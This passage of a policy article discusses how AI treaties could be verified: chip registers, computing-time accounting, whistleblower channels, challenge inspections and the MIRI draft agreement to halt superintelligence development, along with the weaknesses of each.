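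A hidden warhead fits the objection better, since inspectors could easily miss one even under a treaty that otherwise worked well. But its owner has only that one warhead, which needs guards, maintenance and a means of delivery, and can be used only once. Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI treaties through hardware would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed. But he is discussing rules on training models with industrial quantities of chips, which are much easier to find than a stored file.

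### What would make a hidden copy less useful

Running a hidden copy takes AI chips, so monitoring chips could restrict what its holder could do with it. The two-terabyte model would need the memory of 25 H100s, or of seven if compressed to four bits a weight, plus working space. But Baker and colleagues designed their system for very large operations. They acknowledge that small ones could go undetected within the margin of error of sensors such as power meters, and would need so few people that whistleblowers and interviews would probably not be reliable ways to detect them. They also say it is unclear whether a leading model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

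Scher and Thiergart think other governments could infer from a country's economic or military gains from using a model that the model is more capable than the country admits. But they expect two important uses, hacking and further AI research, to be hard to detect this way.

Training leaves far more evidence than copying does. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that builders, chip suppliers and finance staff may also know about a secret data centre. To let these people speak safely, they suggest that a state regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last equally long, so the state could not use the length of a visit to tell who had reported something.

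Inspectors could use testimony and training records to establish that a model had existed and ask why it was not on the list, much as they used South Africa's operating records to check its declared uranium. This could help make the list of models fairly complete, but it would do little for the list of copies, because training records do not show how many copies of a model its owner later made.

A hidden copy also becomes less valuable as newer models overtake it, so a government that can train a better model has little reason to risk exposure by hiding an old one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities evolve in cycles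 of 6 to 24 months.

This reassurance depends on continued AI progress, which some treaties would aim to stop. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden model could stay close to the best available for years. Some dangers also don't depend on how a model ranks against others. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could probably still do so in 2030.

Encryption might make spare copies useless. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, discuss encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not run it without access to one of those chips. Baker and colleagues think this might allow a developer to show that its model was contained and that inspectors knew of all its uses, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the chips may not be secure enough.

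Scher and Thiergart also raise the more speculative possibility of running a small but essential part of the model's calculations only in a monitored data centre, so that no copy would work without that part. Either safeguard must be in place before anyone could copy the complete, unencrypted weights, because a single earlier copy would defeat it.

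## Declaring chips, data centres and training runs in place of models

Most proposals for AI treaties would have states declare their AI chips, the data centres that house them and the training runs that use them, because chips are harder to duplicate than models. A chip, like a can of plutonium, can be in only one place at a time, and making another takes one of the most specialised factories in the world. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

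In 2023, Baker studied nuclear arms control to find ways to check such declarations. He looked at treaties that keep new states from getting nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind of treaty had no known major failure, and each had followed a weaker one. The IAEA, for example, inspected research reactors before it covered every nuclear plant in a state. Baker therefore advised governments to start early with an incomplete inspection system for AI chips whose powers they could quickly extend. By his rough estimate, inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less, as long as nobody could use ordinary consumer chips to get around the rules.

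Chips are easier to track than the other things AI developers need, because high-end AI chips have few other uses and thousands of them fill a building. Baker and colleagues point out that datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Power lines are easy to see, but factories and cities need electricity too. Skilled staff can change jobs, and much of their work has nothing to do with large AI projects.

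### What inspectors would have to establish

The framework of Baker and colleagues covers operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months. The owner would declare its chips and what it used them for, and inspectors would then have to establish three things:

- the declared uses are accurate, and follow the treaty's rules
- the known data centres did no other large piece of work
- no large hidden collection of chips exists.

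Checking the declared uses tests whether the declaration is correct. The other two checks test whether it is complete. Inspectors can carry out one of them inside buildings they already know about, but the other requires a search for buildings they don't.

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and one training run. It could cheat by describing the run falsely, running a secret project on the same chips, or hiding another 5,000 chips in a warehouse. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching the false description, an 80% chance of catching the secret project and a 20% chance of finding the warehouse, the company would do best to use the warehouse. The system would then have only a 20% chance of detecting the violation, however good the other checks were. A company could also split a prohibited project evenly between declared and hidden chips, so the group suggests setting the limit for each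 check at half the size of the violation that inspectors want to catch.

A treaty that only capped how many chips a state could own would need less verification than one that also restricted their use. Inspectors would have to confirm the declared total and look for hidden chips, but they would not need to check what the chips were doing.

### Accounting for computing time

To find undeclared work in a known data centre, inspectors could borrow the idea of the material balance. They would compare the hours that the chips were busy with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

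unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours in use − declared operations / (operations a chip can perform in an hour × efficiency)

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and electricity meters show that they were busy for a total of 6.25 million chip-hours in a month. The company declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At top speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 50% efficiency, meaning that half of that speed goes into useful work, the run should have taken 5 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.25 million unexplained.

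The company might reply that its software reached only 40% efficiency. If so, the run did take 6.25 million hours and nothing is missing. If the company is lying, the unexplained hours were enough for a secret run of about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. Efficiency plays the same role here as measurement error in a plutonium plant, but it varies far more. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

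One proposal is for inspectors to assume that every company's software is highly efficient, so that a company gains nothing by hiding how good its software is. This would make some honest companies look suspicious, so inspectors might have to help them reach the assumed efficiency.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. The estimate is complicated because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and because their power use depends on the kind of numbers they handle and on how well the building cools them. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Another option is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, although a cheat might learn to imitate that pattern.

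The computing balance is only a partial substitute for the nuclear one. Inspectors who lose access to a plutonium store can come back and measure it again, but past computing leaves nothing to measure. If the meters were off for a month, inspectors could reconstruct that month's use only from records the owner kept. The balance also covers only known data centres, just as a plutonium plant's accounts could not reveal a secret reactor.

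### How the six layers overlap

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each meant to cover all the questions in their framework, so that one layer can fail without leaving a gap.

Security features inside the chips would show inspectors most clearly how the chips are used. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. Chips could also block prohibited jobs, even in hidden data centres. But researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and owners usually can't repair such a flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

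A precise system of network taps and power sensors might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The devices also can't detect a warehouse that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors would therefore follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction and check that each was where its owner said.

The remaining layers depend on people. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, Meta 529 on Llama 3, and Google 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 300 people in a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. AI systems that take over engineering work would lower the chance further, because fewer people would know about the project.

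An employee may have evidence of a violation without realising it. For example, an engineer who worked on a project described as a weather model might notice that the company's declaration doesn't list one. The group therefore suggests letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the inspectors can see. Interviews could catch staff who try to hide a violation but give inconsistent accounts. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but most countries would have to rely on what the American and Chinese agencies found.

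### A treaty text with a chip register

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete agreement based on these ideas in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its governing council, and a technical body would receive the declarations.

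Each member would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and either move it to a declared facility or declare the building it was already in. The owner could keep the chips. By the same deadline, the member would submit a register of the chips and the equipment that connects them, listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days.

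A member would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving AI chips. Inspectors could watch the move. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report 1,000 chips as scrap and repair them in secret. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft would require supervised destruction before a member could take an item off the list.

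The draft also requires members to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and it prohibits larger ones. The member would report the code, data and expected computing in advance, and both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. Officials would therefore know of each medium-sized model that a member trained openly after the agreement began.

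Since few companies can make advanced chips, inspectors could compare the register with factory records. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. If factories had shipped a million chips to a country, inspectors had certified the destruction of 50,000, and the register listed 930,000, then 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Together, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

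However, the missing chips might be legal. The register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so the 20,000 could be in 1,250 separate groups of 16. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain once members have catalogued the clusters. But they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and factory records won't show where those ended up.

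### Why the line is at 16 chips

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. An H100 running at half its top speed with eight-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stayed below the limit could carry out small training runs without telling anyone, but a prohibited run would take years. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

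Scher and colleagues give the corresponding times for larger clusters, and a timetable for finding them:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
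| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors could find the largest clusters without much help. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, so they need heavy power lines, which satellites can see. An owner might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, so the plan includes visits to smelters. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. The police would need sales records, informers and undercover operations against smugglers to find groups that small.

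The timetable conflicts with the treaty text. Each member must submit a register of all its clusters above the limit by day 120, but the plan gives the authorities until the second year to locate those between 16 and 100 chips. A member could make every effort and still submit an incomplete list, as Albania did with its forgotten mustard agent. Other members would have trouble telling an accidental omission from a deliberate one. The consequences would be smaller than in Albania's case, though, because a forgotten cluster of 50 chips would take about eight months to complete a prohibited run.

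### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft would let any member request an inspection but require the council to approve it by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so an American request to inspect a Chinese site would need China's agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published earlier with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The November version dropped the majority vote, presumably because neither power would let other states decide who may enter its military sites.

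Once the council had approved an inspection, the rules would be stricter than those for chemical weapons. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days for an undeclared chemical site. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches matter because three servers with eight chips each would exceed the limit and fit in a van. But each inspector would need the inspected state's approval, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

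The United States and China would also each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Scher and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers by cancelling any contract that barred them from reporting and by offering them and their families asylum. The United States might therefore know enough to act outside the treaty even if China vetoed an inspection. The veto would itself be evidence of a violation, though an innocent state might also veto an inspection to protect military secrets.

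Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala researchers who wrote about the inspectors at Votkinsk, argue for automatic triggers because states rarely accuse one another, as the unused right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests. Agreed evidence would set off an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

Inspectors might, for example, automatically visit any undeclared building that drew more than five megawatts without an obvious reason. That is enough power for about 7,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Nobody would have to reveal a spy or risk a counter-accusation, and nobody would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Routine nuclear inspections already work without accusations, which is one reason they are so common.

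The trigger level is hard to choose. A state that knew the trigger was five megawatts could avoid it by building two four-megawatt sites. Lowering the trigger would cause more false alarms. In a country with 1,000 large power users, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean 30 inspections, more than the draft's yearly limit. The trigger also depends on data about power use, and a government that controls its own electricity records could falsify them. Measurements from satellites or jointly installed meters would be harder to fake.

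The two approaches could work together. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and then temporarily pausing the chips in question. An automatic trigger could start the early steps, when the stakes are low, and the council could decide on the later ones. Governments would then at least not have to choose between ignoring a suspicion and making a public accusation.

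### What a chip register leaves out

Under the draft, the register would include details of a government's chips but not of its model weights, so a government could declare every chip it owned and still keep a powerful older model on a drive.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, and the researchers accept that preventing people from using them is not feasible. They think governments can prevent large changes to such models, so the draft prohibits using more than 10²³ operations to train an older model further.

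Smaller changes would remain possible. Anyone with 16 H100s could train an old model further for a week without reaching the reporting threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so 10²² operations would be enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on another 24 billion tokens. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation.

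Running a model does not take many chips either. An owner could run two copies of a compressed trillion-weight model, on about seven H100s each, without declaring anything. Two copies would be too few for a mass service or a large automated workforce, but they might be enough to plan a cyberattack or advise someone making a biological weapon.

Even in a monitored data centre, inspectors would find training easier to rule out than dangerous use. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow inference but prevent training, though these would not separate harmless inference from harmful inference. Scher and colleagues based their draft on the judgement that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They add that once a model can cause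 catastrophic harm just by running, a treaty must also control inference, by more intrusive means. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was not a catastrophe, but it is a sign that this assumption is becoming harder to defend.

The limit of 16 chips would also become less protective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, when the treaty would have to cover consumer computers.

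They would therefore restrict research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. These restrictions would be far harder to verify than a chip register, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research. Baker and colleagues don't think any system can prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before others catch up, a more modest aim than a halt lasting decades.

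### Secrets, late detection and the trouble with counting

Daley objected in 2026 that better monitoring also exposes secrets. An inspector who looks closely enough at a data centre to rule out a prohibited training run may also learn about a company's methods or an army's plans, so the states with the most secrets to protect have the most reason to refuse inspection.

The usual reply is that inspectors could run their tests on a trusted cluster that reveals only whether the declaration has passed. Once someone has built the equipment, this could protect weights and training methods reasonably well, but it would not hide where the buildings are. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips in declared facilities partly because that makes the chips easier to disable, and their draft allows military strikes as a last resort against a state that develops superintelligence. A register would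 therefore give an enemy the locations of potential targets. Iran has given a similar reason for keeping inspectors out. The United States and the Soviet Union did exchange the locations of their nuclear bases, but each could retaliate if the other attacked, and most states that own AI chips have no such deterrent.

Daley's other objection is that detection after someone has copied a model comes too late. This is hard to answer for weights that already exist, because inspectors can't recover a copy even if they prove it was taken. Declaring training runs is meant to avoid the problem by letting inspectors intervene before the finished weights exist.

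Whether inspectors could catch a hidden training run in time depends on its size. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 117 days, which leaves time for a tip, a request and an inspection. But 1,000 hidden chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in 12 days, so the owner could start and finish between two updates of the register. The low threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft adds a margin of safety against better algorithms but gives inspectors less time to react.

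Dodge and Hochberg reject counting and capping for AI altogether. Arms control treaties have long used this approach. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each navy had to scrap, and the 1991 START agreement allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Both treaties relied on each listed weapon being about as powerful the next year. Chips are different because new software can make the same chip three times as useful.

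Supporters can answer that the thresholds need not stay fixed. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A chip register is also useful apart from any cap, because inspectors can use it to see where a large training run could take place, even if it is a poor measure of how powerful a state's AI is. The objection is much stronger against a treaty that relied on a chip limit alone, since two states with equal numbers of chips could hold very different models.

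Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, had accepted anything of this kind when Scher and colleagues published their draft. Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A short-lived US requirement to report large computing clusters had already ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. The two countries had agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but that was a statement of principle without inspections.

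Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a gradual route as one hypothetical path. The two governments would begin by sharing information about AI developments and making limited declarations of hardware. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location of the data centres. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they had. The annual reports would come closer to a declaration of models than anything in the final treaty text, but they would leave out the weights and algorithms, and nobody would inspect them at that stage.
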